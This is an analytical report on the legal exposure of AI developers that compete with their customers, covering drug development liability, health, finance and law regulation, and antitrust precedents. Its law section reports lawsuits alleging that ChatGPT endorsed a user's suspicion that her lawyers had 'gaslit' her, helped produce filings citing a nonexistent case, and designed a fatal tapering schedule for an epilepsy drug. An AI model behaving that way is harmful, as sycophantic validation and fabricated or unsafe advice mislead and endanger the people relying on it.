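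In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). They include defining clearly what a model is for, matching the checks to the risk, and monitoring the model over time. ArentFox Schiff's *Model Behavior* interprets them as covering software vendors as well as sponsors. But they are not formal guidance (Bleifer, *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, 2026), so a vendor would not break the law just by ignoring them.

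The EMA had already gone a little further than the FDA's draft. In a 2024 paper, it advised companies to apply its standards even to AI used in drug discovery if the results are part of the evidence regulators review.

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, a point still disputed in the United States. The developer counts as the manufacturer, whether customers download the software or use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law. It is unclear how the date applies to an online model that a company released earlier and keeps selling. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

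Injured people must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume whichever of them the claimant shows is likely, or both. A contract between the developer and the drug company cannot reduce what either owes the injured person.

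Participants would have trouble arguing that the model is a component of the drug, because the directive requires a component to be integrated into the product or connected with it. They could instead argue that the model was itself a defective product. The developer would reply that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, in a case under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though a column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The participants' case looks stronger than the one against the newspaper because their complaint is that software worked badly, but no court has decided the point.

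An approved medicine is clearly a product under the directive, but a drug given only to trial participants may not count as being on the market or in service. Separate EU rules require countries to have a system, such as insurance, for compensating people injured in trials. The biotech company couldn't recover its own losses under the directive, which protects only people, their private property and their personal data files.

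The EU's AI Act adds little here. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) advises that most uses of AI in developing and making medicines fall outside its high-risk rules.

### How much loss stays with the customer

Anthropic's standard terms supply the model "as is" and make customers responsible for checking whether its answers suit their purpose. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits and cap other liability at one year's fees, which is $2 million in this example. OpenAI's terms are much the same. The loss figures below are invented.

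| The biotech company's loss | Amount | Who would pay under such terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for participants | $15m | The company and its insurer, with a possible contribution from the supplier under the cap |
| Money spent on the failed drug | $45m | The company, with a possible contribution under the same cap |
| Profit the drug might have earned | $200m | The company |

The supplier would pay at most $2 million of the $260 million, leaving the biotech company and its insurer with more than 99%. A negotiated cap of five times the company's annual fees would still leave them with over 96%. The company could not easily avoid the cap by suing for negligence, because American courts usually let the contract govern purely financial losses between businesses.

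Suppliers offer indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but that promise does not cover an injured participant's claim. However, the contract's liability cap does not limit what participants could win from the supplier, because they never signed the contract.

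### What changes when the supplier is a competitor

Nearly all of this would be the same if the supplier had no drugs of its own. Any software company may want to hide an embarrassing defect, but most gain nothing when a customer's drug fails. The developer in this example does gain, because its own arthritis drug moves ahead of the customer's.

Customers could also benefit from the developer's drug programme, because its chemists may find faults in the model that an ordinary software company would miss. Fixing them in the next version makes the model safer for everyone, but it doesn't help a company that relied on the old version and is already dosing patients. That company needs to know to recheck its earlier results, and the developer could release the fix without telling it.

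The developer's knowledge would also make it easier to sue. Suppose that after finding the blind spot, the developer ordered its own chemists to test every liver prediction in human cells. A company's internal rules do not by themselves set the legal standard of care, but the participants' lawyers could use this one to show that the developer knew of the risk and had a cheap way to reduce it. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety measures adopted after an injury to prove negligence, but that protection would not cover a rule adopted three months before the clinical trial.

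In Europe, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose own chemists had found the defect could hardly use that defence. The cap on damages could also fail if a court treated the developer's silence about a known defect as wilful. That would depend on which employees knew, since someone in the drug team may have understood the danger when the staff who dealt with customers did not.

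A developer that becomes a sponsor takes on duties that it disclaims as a supplier. Anthropic already warns investors in its prospectus about risks from laboratory safety, regulatory compliance and failed research, as 刘 reports. Once its first human trial began, the company would have to review safety information about its own drug promptly, while telling customers that they are responsible for checking the model's answers. These positions are legally consistent because the duties attach to different roles, but a jury might not be sympathetic.

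The sponsor's duty to review safety information could conflict with customers' confidentiality. Anthropic runs its drug programmes inside the company that receives customers' prompts. If those prompts showed that blocking a protein damages the heart, and Anthropic was testing a drug that blocks it, Anthropic would arguably have received safety information that its drug team was not allowed to see. The FDA probably wouldn't expect a sponsor to search its customers' files, but the rule on reviewing safety information makes no exception for those files. Isomorphic largely avoids this problem because it is a separate company from Google.

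### Would the supplier have to disclose the defect?

No existing rule clearly requires the developer to warn the biotech company before anyone is hurt.

| Possible duty | Would it require a warning? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA safety reports | No, a sponsor reports on its own drugs and not on a model its rivals use | Settled |
| Reports of faulty medical devices | Only if the model counts as a medical device, which is unlikely for a general research tool | Inference |
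| EU AI Act | Possibly, if the customer builds the model into its own AI system, because the developer must document the model's limitations | The duty is settled, but its use here is untested |
| Supplier's contract | Not under the standard terms | A reading of the terms |
| Laws against deception | Only if the developer makes claims about the model that it knows to be false or misleading | The principle is settled, but its use here is untested |
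| Duty to warn after a sale | Perhaps, in American states that recognise it | Inference |

The EU also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, including malfunctions that lead indirectly to serious harm to health. That duty would arise only after the participants had been injured.

The duty to warn after a sale is the best argument for disclosure. In states that recognise it, a seller that learns of a substantial danger must warn buyers if it can identify and reach them and the danger is serious enough to justify the effort. An AI developer can email its customers at almost no cost. The biotech company would still have to persuade a court that the model is a product, or that the same duty applies to a service. It would also have to show that the developer understood that the model's occasional errors about the liver put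 patients in danger, not just that the errors occurred.

A drug company can avoid much of this uncertainty with a notice clause in its contract. The clause could require the supplier to report, within ten days, any serious fault that the supplier's own drug scientists find in a model the customer uses. The report would not reveal which drug the scientists were working on. A large drugmaker may be able to get such a clause, but a small biotech company, which is the least able to survive a failed trial, probably has too little bargaining power.

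## Do the same conflicts arise in health care, finance and law?

AI developers already sell finished products in health care, finance and law, though they do not yet sell medicines. Their closest competitors in these three fields are usually software companies that use the developers' models to build tools for professionals, as Cursor does for programmers, rather than the hospitals, banks and law firms themselves.

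### Health care

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot, and ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for hospitals. The same month Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which helps hospitals and insurers with billing, appeals and requests to approve treatment.

OpenAI's hospital product includes templates for discharge summaries and clinical letters. When it announced the product, OpenAI (2026) named Abridge and Ambience, which sell automated clinical documentation, as companies that use its models. Anthropic also invites start-ups to use Claude to build scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes.

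In April OpenAI began offering ChatGPT for Clinicians, which helps with documentation and other tasks, free to American doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. Companies that pay OpenAI for every use of a model then have to compete with an OpenAI product that is free to doctors, which looks like a margin squeeze. But the free product does not connect to hospitals' record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, and hospitals will pay for software that does. That advantage is shrinking, because in September OpenAI linked its paid hospital product to Epic, a leading American records system, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026).

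Kamal Singh of the investment firm WestBridge Capital expects AI developers to hurt consumer wellness and nutrition apps such as Noom and Zoe the most. In MedCity News' *What Does OpenAI and Anthropic's Healthcare Push Mean for the Industry?* (2026), he said that companies managing chronic diseases would be hurt less because they have years of data on their patients, especially if they also employ clinicians.

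In health care, the most sensitive information is the patient's record. The main American privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and the suppliers that handle records for them. OpenAI signs contracts with hospitals under this law and may use the records only as the contract and the law allow. Patient data therefore has a firewall enforced by a regulator, which drug companies do not have for their molecules. HIPAA does not protect Abridge's own secrets, such as which features doctors use most or what it plans to launch next, so their protection depends on ordinary contracts.

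HIPAA does not cover consumer apps, so a hospital's record loses its HIPAA protection once the patient moves it into ChatGPT Health. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that break their promises about such data, and Washington State has its own health data law. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center therefore slightly overstates the gap when she says, in Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, that OpenAI "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises". OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train models on this data. Still, a firm that sells to hospitals must meet HIPAA's requirements to hold a record that OpenAI can get from the patient without meeting them.

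### Finance

Anthropic released tools for investment banking in February 2026, including one it built with the data company FactSet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). Rogo and Hebbia sell AI that does the research and analysis junior bankers would otherwise do. *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises a report that Anthropic aimed its new finance features at start-ups such as Rogo.

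The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* describes start-ups whose sales are rising so far, alongside doubts about whether Anthropic and OpenAI will eventually put them out of business. Rising sales show that customers have not left, but a start-up can sell more and still earn less if it has to cut prices or pay more for its models.

Financial information can be worth money immediately. Suppose a bank asks a model to value a company that its client plans to buy for 30% more than the market price. Anyone who saw the request could buy $10 million of the target's shares and make about $3 million when the client announced its offer. Trading on the request would be a crime. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who traded on a takeover his firm was working on could be guilty of securities fraud, even though he owed no duty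 to the target's shareholders. A developer's employee who traded on a bank's prompts would be in a similar position. But a developer that copied the way Rogo builds a valuation would be unlikely to face a comparable criminal case.

American law also limits who can own a bank. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls an ordinary bank can do little business outside finance, so Anthropic could not own one and go on selling Claude to drugmakers and programmers. Industrial banks, which some states charter, are an exception. The Act protects banks from an AI supplier that would compete with them for deposits, but it doesn't protect Rogo, which is not a bank. Nor does it protect investment advisers, because an AI developer could register as one itself.

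The rules on outside technology suppliers matter more to firms that already use AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers most kinds of financial firm. A firm that relies on a supplier for an important function must have the right to audit the supplier and a plan for leaving it. The plan is meant for outages and bankruptcies, but it also helps a firm leave a supplier that has become a competitor.

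European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, inspect its premises and fine it for refusing to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks can get Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Supervisors may therefore find it easier to inspect the company that hosts the model than the company that makes it.

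Three US bank regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers in 2023. It advises banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and bar it from using the bank's information for anything except the service. The guidance is not binding, but an older law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets regulators examine certain services as if the bank performed them itself. These rules do not cover private equity firms, which also buy from companies such as Rogo and Hebbia.

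### Law

Anthropic offers its legal tools alongside competitors' products. According to Parameter's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Small Business with QuickBooks and Microsoft 365 integration*, the legal package Anthropic launched in May 2026 includes 12 Anthropic plug-ins for work such as employment law and litigation, and also gives subscribers access to products from Thomson Reuters and Harvey. Amazon similarly sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers.

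Thomson Reuters uses Anthropic's Claude and sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers with more than a million users. Constellation Research's *Anthropic vs. SaaS* reports that its chief executive, Steve Hasker, appeared on a panel of customers at an Anthropic launch. Thomson Reuters probably has less reason to worry about competition from Anthropic because it owns Westlaw, a legal database that an AI developer could not easily rebuild.

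Harvey depends more on its suppliers. Sacra's *Anthropic legal plugin pressures Harvey* says Harvey dropped its own legal model after general-purpose models beat it on the company's test of legal work. Harvey now sells mostly the software around the model, such as review steps, security controls and instructions that reflect how each law firm works. It has to send some of those instructions to the supplier with every request. Sacra does not suggest that any supplier has copied them, but they are the part of Harvey's product that a competitor would most like to see. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) puts the combined value of Harvey and its rival Legora at $20 billion, so investors evidently think this software is worth a lot.

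Lawyers' duty of confidentiality gives law firms a strong reason to check their suppliers' terms. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. Law firms were among the customers that resisted Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. Harvey benefits from its customers' caution, because a supplier that wants law firms' business has to offer protection that also covers Harvey's requests.

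Most American states also forbid people who are not lawyers to own law firms. Arizona has allowed it since 2021, and England has for about a decade longer. In 2025 the English regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. A developer could therefore own a law firm in some places while selling Claude or ChatGPT to the firm's rivals, which would be the same dual role Anthropic has in drugs. Elsewhere the ownership rule protects law firms from this kind of competition, but not software companies such as Harvey.

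### Does licensing keep developers out?

An AI developer doesn't need a licence to sell tools to licensed professionals, so licensing does not protect Harvey or Abridge from competition with AI developers. Whether it protects lawyers and doctors depends partly on how courts treat chatbots that advise the public.

The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Chicago over the use of ChatGPT by Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in 2024. According to the insurer, her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen the case. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it said she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. One filing cited a case that did not exist. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for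 Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people who represent themselves, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that an unlicensed friend who gave the same help would clearly have broken Illinois law. He notes that Illinois has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but that Nippon Life sued under an older law written for individuals. Even if OpenAI wins, the 1917 ban could still threaten it. Nippon Life could also win without a ruling on licensing. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life's other claims require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone.

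A similar dispute has begun in medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

For now, licensing rules probably give AI developers an advantage over licensed professionals in advising the public. If a law firm had given Dela Torre the same advice, it could face a malpractice claim and its lawyers could lose their licences, while OpenAI has so far relied mainly on disclaimers and terms of use. Her conversations may also have less legal protection than conversations with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about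 his case were not privileged, although conversations with his lawyer would have been.

The loss to law firms may be smaller than this suggests, because many people who ask a chatbot for legal help could never have afforded a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves. If courts made developers stop helping such people, the developers might try harder to sell to lawyers, and Harvey would face stronger competition.

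Legislators can also override the courts. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed the law to allow such software if it carried a clear warning that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

### What OpenAI has asked for

Developers can try to influence rules that bind their customers as well as themselves. In *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (April 2026), OpenAI asks policymakers to make medical data easier for AI to use and to stop organisations from blocking access to it. It wants patients to be able to transfer laboratory results, pharmacy data and home monitor readings as well as hospital records. Hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and medical records companies, some of which are OpenAI's customers, would do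 most of the work, and OpenAI would be well placed to receive the data.

Specialist drug companies hope their private data will protect them from the frontier developers, so wider access could weaken one of their main advantages. But the proposal would also help patients and smaller AI companies, and OpenAI also proposes removing identifying details and setting strong limits on the use of sensitive records for training.

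OpenAI also wants universities, national laboratories and non-profit institutes to have lasting access to the most advanced AI, which would presumably mean spending public money on models like its own. The proposal does not extend this access to small biotech companies, although they may find it hardest to qualify for restricted models. The remaining requests are for training and investment in computing, laboratories and trial capacity. OpenAI made the same four requests to the White House science office. None of them would loosen drug sponsors' duties or reduce AI suppliers' liability.

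Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* calls the report a policy pitch and contrasts its optimism with a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, which found that drugs discovered with AI had failed in phase 2 trials about as often as other drugs.

In a separate blueprint for health care, OpenAI asks regulators to clarify the rules for medical AI software and to review higher-risk systems for diagnosis and treatment, according to Advisory Board (2026). The company also says AI should not pose as a health professional. David Blumenthal, a Harvard professor who once coordinated federal policy on health IT, responded that OpenAI was "trying to have their cake and eat it too". A review process could be sensible and still give OpenAI an advantage over its customers, because a start-up whose only product is a diagnostic tool would have to go through it, while a general chatbot that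 tells users to see a doctor might not.

### How the sectors compare with drugs

| Sector | What a copied idea could be worth to the developer | What happens if the developer refuses service | Who can inspect the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Billions, if a patent follows | Research slows while the company switches models | The FDA, if the developer takes on trial duties |
| Health care | The value of a software feature | Scribes may stop working and staff lose record summaries | The US health department, on patient privacy |
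| Finance | Millions within days from a takeover, but trading on it is a crime | Software firms may lose their product; banks fall back on exit plans | EU supervisors, if they designate it as critical; US bank regulators, for some services |
| Law | Little from a client's file, more from a legal software firm's methods | Software firms may lose their product, and lawyers may miss deadlines | Nobody with a general power; bar authorities discipline lawyers |

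A copied idea is worth most in drug development because a patent can turn it into years of exclusive sales. In finance, a tip about a planned takeover makes money sooner, but only once. In law, Anthropic could copy a feature from Harvey, a legal AI company, but Harvey could still sell it.

An AI developer that refused service would hurt software companies such as Windsurf most, whereas a drug company would still have its molecules and laboratories. For the public, the worst case is probably a hospital losing a tool its staff use to check patients' medications, because patients could be harmed before the hospital found a replacement.

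Financial supervisors have the strongest inspection powers of the three sectors, but they use them to keep banks running safely. An inspector could check whether a bank could operate for a week without Claude and still not examine whether Anthropic had treated Rogo fairly.

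## What have platform antitrust cases decided about suppliers that compete with their users?

How fairly an AI developer must treat customers such as Rogo or Novo Nordisk is mainly a matter for competition law, which applies in every industry. Competition law lets companies compete with their customers, and most may favour their own businesses as much as they like, but companies with a lot of market power face limits. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. A company is dominant, roughly, if it can act without worrying much about competitors or customers. In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly shutting out competitors.

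No court appears to have applied either law to an AI developer that sells models to drug companies. The closest cases involve a search engine, an online shop, a car display, a messaging app and an operating system.

### Google Shopping

Google runs a search engine and a comparison shopping service, which lists different shops' offers for a product. From 2008, it displayed its own service's results in eye-catching boxes with pictures. Competing services could appear only as ordinary blue links, and Google's ranking algorithms, including one called Panda, tended to push those links down the page. Google did not apply these algorithms to its own service.

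The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided in 2017 that Google had abused its dominance in internet search in 13 countries by favoring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to position and display competing services by the same methods as its own, but let Google decide how to comply.

Google appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) explains that self-preferencing by a dominant company is not unlawful as a general rule, but that Google's was unlawful because of how the market worked. Comparison services needed visitors from Google to attract shops, people rarely looked beyond the first three to five results, and no other source could replace those visitors. Newcomers would also have found it very hard to challenge Google in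 search.

Google argued that the Commission was forcing it to share a facility. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper delivery network in Austria, a dominant company has to share something it built for its own business only if competitors cannot do without it, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, and the refusal has no objective justification. The Court replied that these conditions don't apply to a company that already gives access but on unfair terms. This ruling would help a drug company that can buy Claude but gets a worse version than Anthropic's own chemists get.

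Claude's biology classifiers are roughly comparable to Google's Panda ranking algorithm. They sent customers' molecular design requests to an older model, while Anthropic's own scientists used Mythos 5. The Commission objected to Google exempting its own service from its ranking rules, not to the rules themselves, and a drug company could make the same complaint about the classifiers. However, Anthropic has a safety reason for its rules, and Google had no comparable justification.

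Google responded to the 2017 decision by letting competing services bid for places in the boxes, with its own shopping service bidding as a separate unit. After the 2024 judgment, idealo, a German price comparison service, said that Google was still favouring itself and that there was no working system to make it comply. idealo had an interest in saying this because it was suing Google for damages, but in November 2025 a Berlin court awarded it about €465 million. The final judgment came nearly 14 years after the Commission opened its case, about as long as it takes to develop a drug.

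### Amazon's promises about sellers' data

Amazon can see what independent sellers on its site sell and how well each product does. In July 2019, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's own retail business was using this information. In November 2020, the Commission provisionally found Amazon dominant in France and Germany, according to its *Antitrust* (2022). It was concerned that Amazon could use sellers' figures to focus on the best-selling products and avoid the normal risks of retail. An AI developer that learned from its customers which drug targets had failed would avoid a much larger risk.

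Amazon ended the case in December 2022 by promising not to use sellers' non-public data in its retail business. The promise covers individual and aggregate data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. If Anthropic made a similar promise, its drug team could not use aggregate data such as the number of requests about obesity across all its customers. Anthropic's standard terms do not clearly forbid that use.

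Amazon's promises about data bind it for five years. An independent trustee monitors them, and the Commission can fine Amazon if it breaks them. But the Commission did not fine Amazon for its earlier conduct and never made a final finding that it had broken the law. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, therefore slightly overstated the outcome when she said, as EUbusiness reported, that Amazon "can no longer abuse its dual role". The case shows what a company may agree to under pressure, but a drug company could not cite it as a ruling that using a customer's data is unlawful.

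### Android Auto

In September 2018 Enel X, which managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric cars, asked Google to make the JuicePass app work with Android Auto. JuicePass is Enel X's app for finding and reserving charging stations, and Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Google first said that it supported only media and messaging apps from other companies, and later cited security and the cost of the work. Google published a template for charging apps in October 2020. The Italian competition authority fined it €102 million the following year.

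Google's appeal led to a ruling that is more useful to customers than *Bronner*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), refusing access to a platform can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, provided its owner built it for other companies to use as well. The refusal can be abusive if access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers, even if that company keeps growing without it. The owner can refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the work needed to provide access within a reasonable time, and it can charge for this.

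Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the finding against Google in October 2025. According to Conventus Law, the court saw no real justification for the refusal, which kept JuicePass off car screens throughout 2020 and into 2021, when electric car sales were growing fast. The court told the authority to recalculate the fine based on how long the abuse had actually lasted.

Anthropic built Claude to sell to others, so Claude resembles Android Auto more than the Austrian delivery network. If Anthropic were dominant and refused to supply a drug company, the company might not have to prove that GPT was an inadequate substitute. *Bronner* would still apply to a model that a developer had built only for its own scientists. A demand for access to Isomorphic's unreleased drug design system would almost certainly fail, because competitors have alternatives such as Boltz-2. The law therefore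 gives developers some reason never to offer their best drug design models to anyone else.

### AI chatbots on WhatsApp

The latest European case involves AI directly, although here the AI developers are the ones asking for access. Meta owns WhatsApp and offers its own assistant, Meta AI, on it. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on competing general-purpose assistants. People could still use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia on WhatsApp until January 2026, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

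In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. The Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026, Meta let the assistants back in for a fee, but the Commission considered this as bad as a ban in practice. The Commission extended its case to Italy in April, so the Italian authority closed its own, as Radiocor's *Meta* reported on 8 June.

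The next day the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the order is temporary and is meant to protect a fast-growing market during the investigation. To issue it, the Commission has to show only that Meta appears at first sight to have broken the law and that waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm.

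Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that smaller European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Its point about the price is fair, but Meta itself had charged these companies nothing before October 2025. The order can last until June 2029. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that they put too much strain on its systems.

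The law firm Steptoe notes that abuse is easier to prove when a company withdraws access than when it never granted it. The firm also thinks the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to the assistants. That test looks too strict after *Android Auto*, because the Commission says Meta developed WhatsApp's business interface for others and had already opened it to them. The order could still fail in court. In 2001 a court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months.

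The Commission acted less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, while Google Shopping's competitors waited more than six years for a decision. This difference matters for drug development because a company that lost access to a model could be too late to file a patent after eight months and almost certainly would be after six years.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022 partly because cases like Google Shopping took so long. The Act sets fixed rules for very large platform companies, known as gatekeepers. To enforce these rules, the Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper is dominant or that a particular practice harmed competition.

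Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on its platform. This makes a promise like Amazon's a rule for all gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from favouring its own products in ranking. Article 6(5) would not stop a developer from giving its own chemists a better model than its customers get, because that does not involve ranking.

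The EU's Digital Markets Act covers only the services that the European Commission designates. It lists ten types, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has a market value of at least €75 billion or enough European revenue. ChatGPT probably has enough users, since OpenAI reported about 120 million a month in the EU for its search feature alone in 2025. Claude's business service might not, because a few thousand drug researchers would add little towards thresholds designed for consumer platforms. The Commission can also investigate and designate a service that doesn't meet the thresholds.

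By the end of 2025 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It had not designated any AI model or virtual assistant. Alphabet and ByteDance have ties to drug design companies, but their gatekeeper duties apply only to listed services such as Google Search and TikTok.

The Act is most likely to cover a drug company's prompts through cloud computing, because its preamble extends the data ban to anything customers put into a designated cloud service. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The investigation did not include Google Cloud, whose parent has the stake in Isomorphic.

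The Act did not help in the WhatsApp case either, although Meta is a gatekeeper. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's obligations fit the case. For example, WhatsApp must open up to competing messaging services, but that rule doesn't mention AI assistants.

### Why American law is harder on customers

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is the best-known American case in which a platform lost for excluding a competitor. Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on standard personal computers. It saw Netscape's browser and the programming language Java as threats to Windows. Java let the same program run on different systems. Microsoft therefore stopped computer makers from removing its browser and made deals with internet providers that excluded Netscape.

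The appeals court applied a test that American courts still use. The government must first show that a monopolist's conduct harms competition. The monopolist can then offer a legitimate reason for the conduct, and the government can try to show that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it. The government had to prove only that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly, not that Netscape would otherwise have broken it.

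The ruling on Java is the most relevant to AI models. Microsoft made its own version of Java, which ran faster on Windows but did not work properly with other versions. The court held that this was lawful, but that Microsoft broke the law by misleading software developers into thinking the programs they wrote with its tools would also run on other systems. Similarly, a dominant AI developer might be allowed to sell drug companies a limited model but not to hide the limits. Anthropic at first hid such a limit in Fable 5, which gave worse answers about AI development.

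The court cancelled an earlier order to split Microsoft in two. A settlement required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces through which its own programs worked with Windows, license some of its technology and stop punishing computer makers that promoted competitors' products. The settlement was due to last five years, but parts of it continued until 2011 because Microsoft was slow to produce usable documentation. Microsoft paid Netscape's owner $750 million in 2003, but by then the browser had lost nearly all its users.

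Microsoft's offence was mostly interfering with other companies' dealings with Netscape. A drug company whose AI supplier refuses to sell to it has a much weaker case. Its best precedent is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales and annoyed skiers, apparently to weaken a smaller competitor, and had no good business reason.

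Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is somewhat similar, because Anthropic gave up sales it had been making voluntarily. But Windsurf had other models to choose from, and a court would probably accept Anthropic's stated shortage of computing power as a business reason if the records supported it.

The Supreme Court has since made cases like *Aspen Skiing* very hard to win. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), an AT&T customer complained that Verizon gave competing telephone companies poor access to its local network. The Court held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to help them, and described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of the law. It reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. It also counted against the claim the fact that a telephone regulator already supervised Verizon's network. No such regulator supervises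 drug companies' access to AI models, so *Trinko* fits their situation slightly less well.

Five years later, *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* ended most American claims about margin squeezes. Internet providers said that AT&T charged them so much for access to its lines, and its own customers so little, that they could not compete. The Court held that if a company has no duty to sell an input to its competitors, it has no duty to sell it at a price that leaves them a profit. The providers would have had to show that AT&T's retail price was below its costs and that AT&T could later recover its losses.

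European courts treat a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right and do not require the input to be indispensable. If Anthropic were dominant, Cursor would therefore have a better case in Europe against Claude Code's subscription prices. In the United States, Cursor would have to prove that the subscriptions lose money.

American law is more generous to private claimants that win, because they can collect three times their losses. The next major test is the case that the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states brought against Amazon in September 2023. They accuse Amazon of punishing sellers that offer lower prices elsewhere, pressing sellers to use its delivery service and favouring its own products in search results. In 2024 a judge in Seattle let most of the case proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The case does not centre on sellers' data, so even a complete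 victory for the commission and the states might not help a drug company worried that its AI supplier will use its prompts to compete with it.

### Could a drug company win?

The first obstacle to applying these cases to AI developers is dominance. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% and rarely find it below 40%. Rieger puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at 41%, just above the lower threshold, but that figure covers every industry. The Commission also found that few people used more than one search engine and that individual users had no bargaining power over Google. By contrast, large drug companies often buy from several AI suppliers, and business customers got Anthropic to change its 30-day storage rule within three months.

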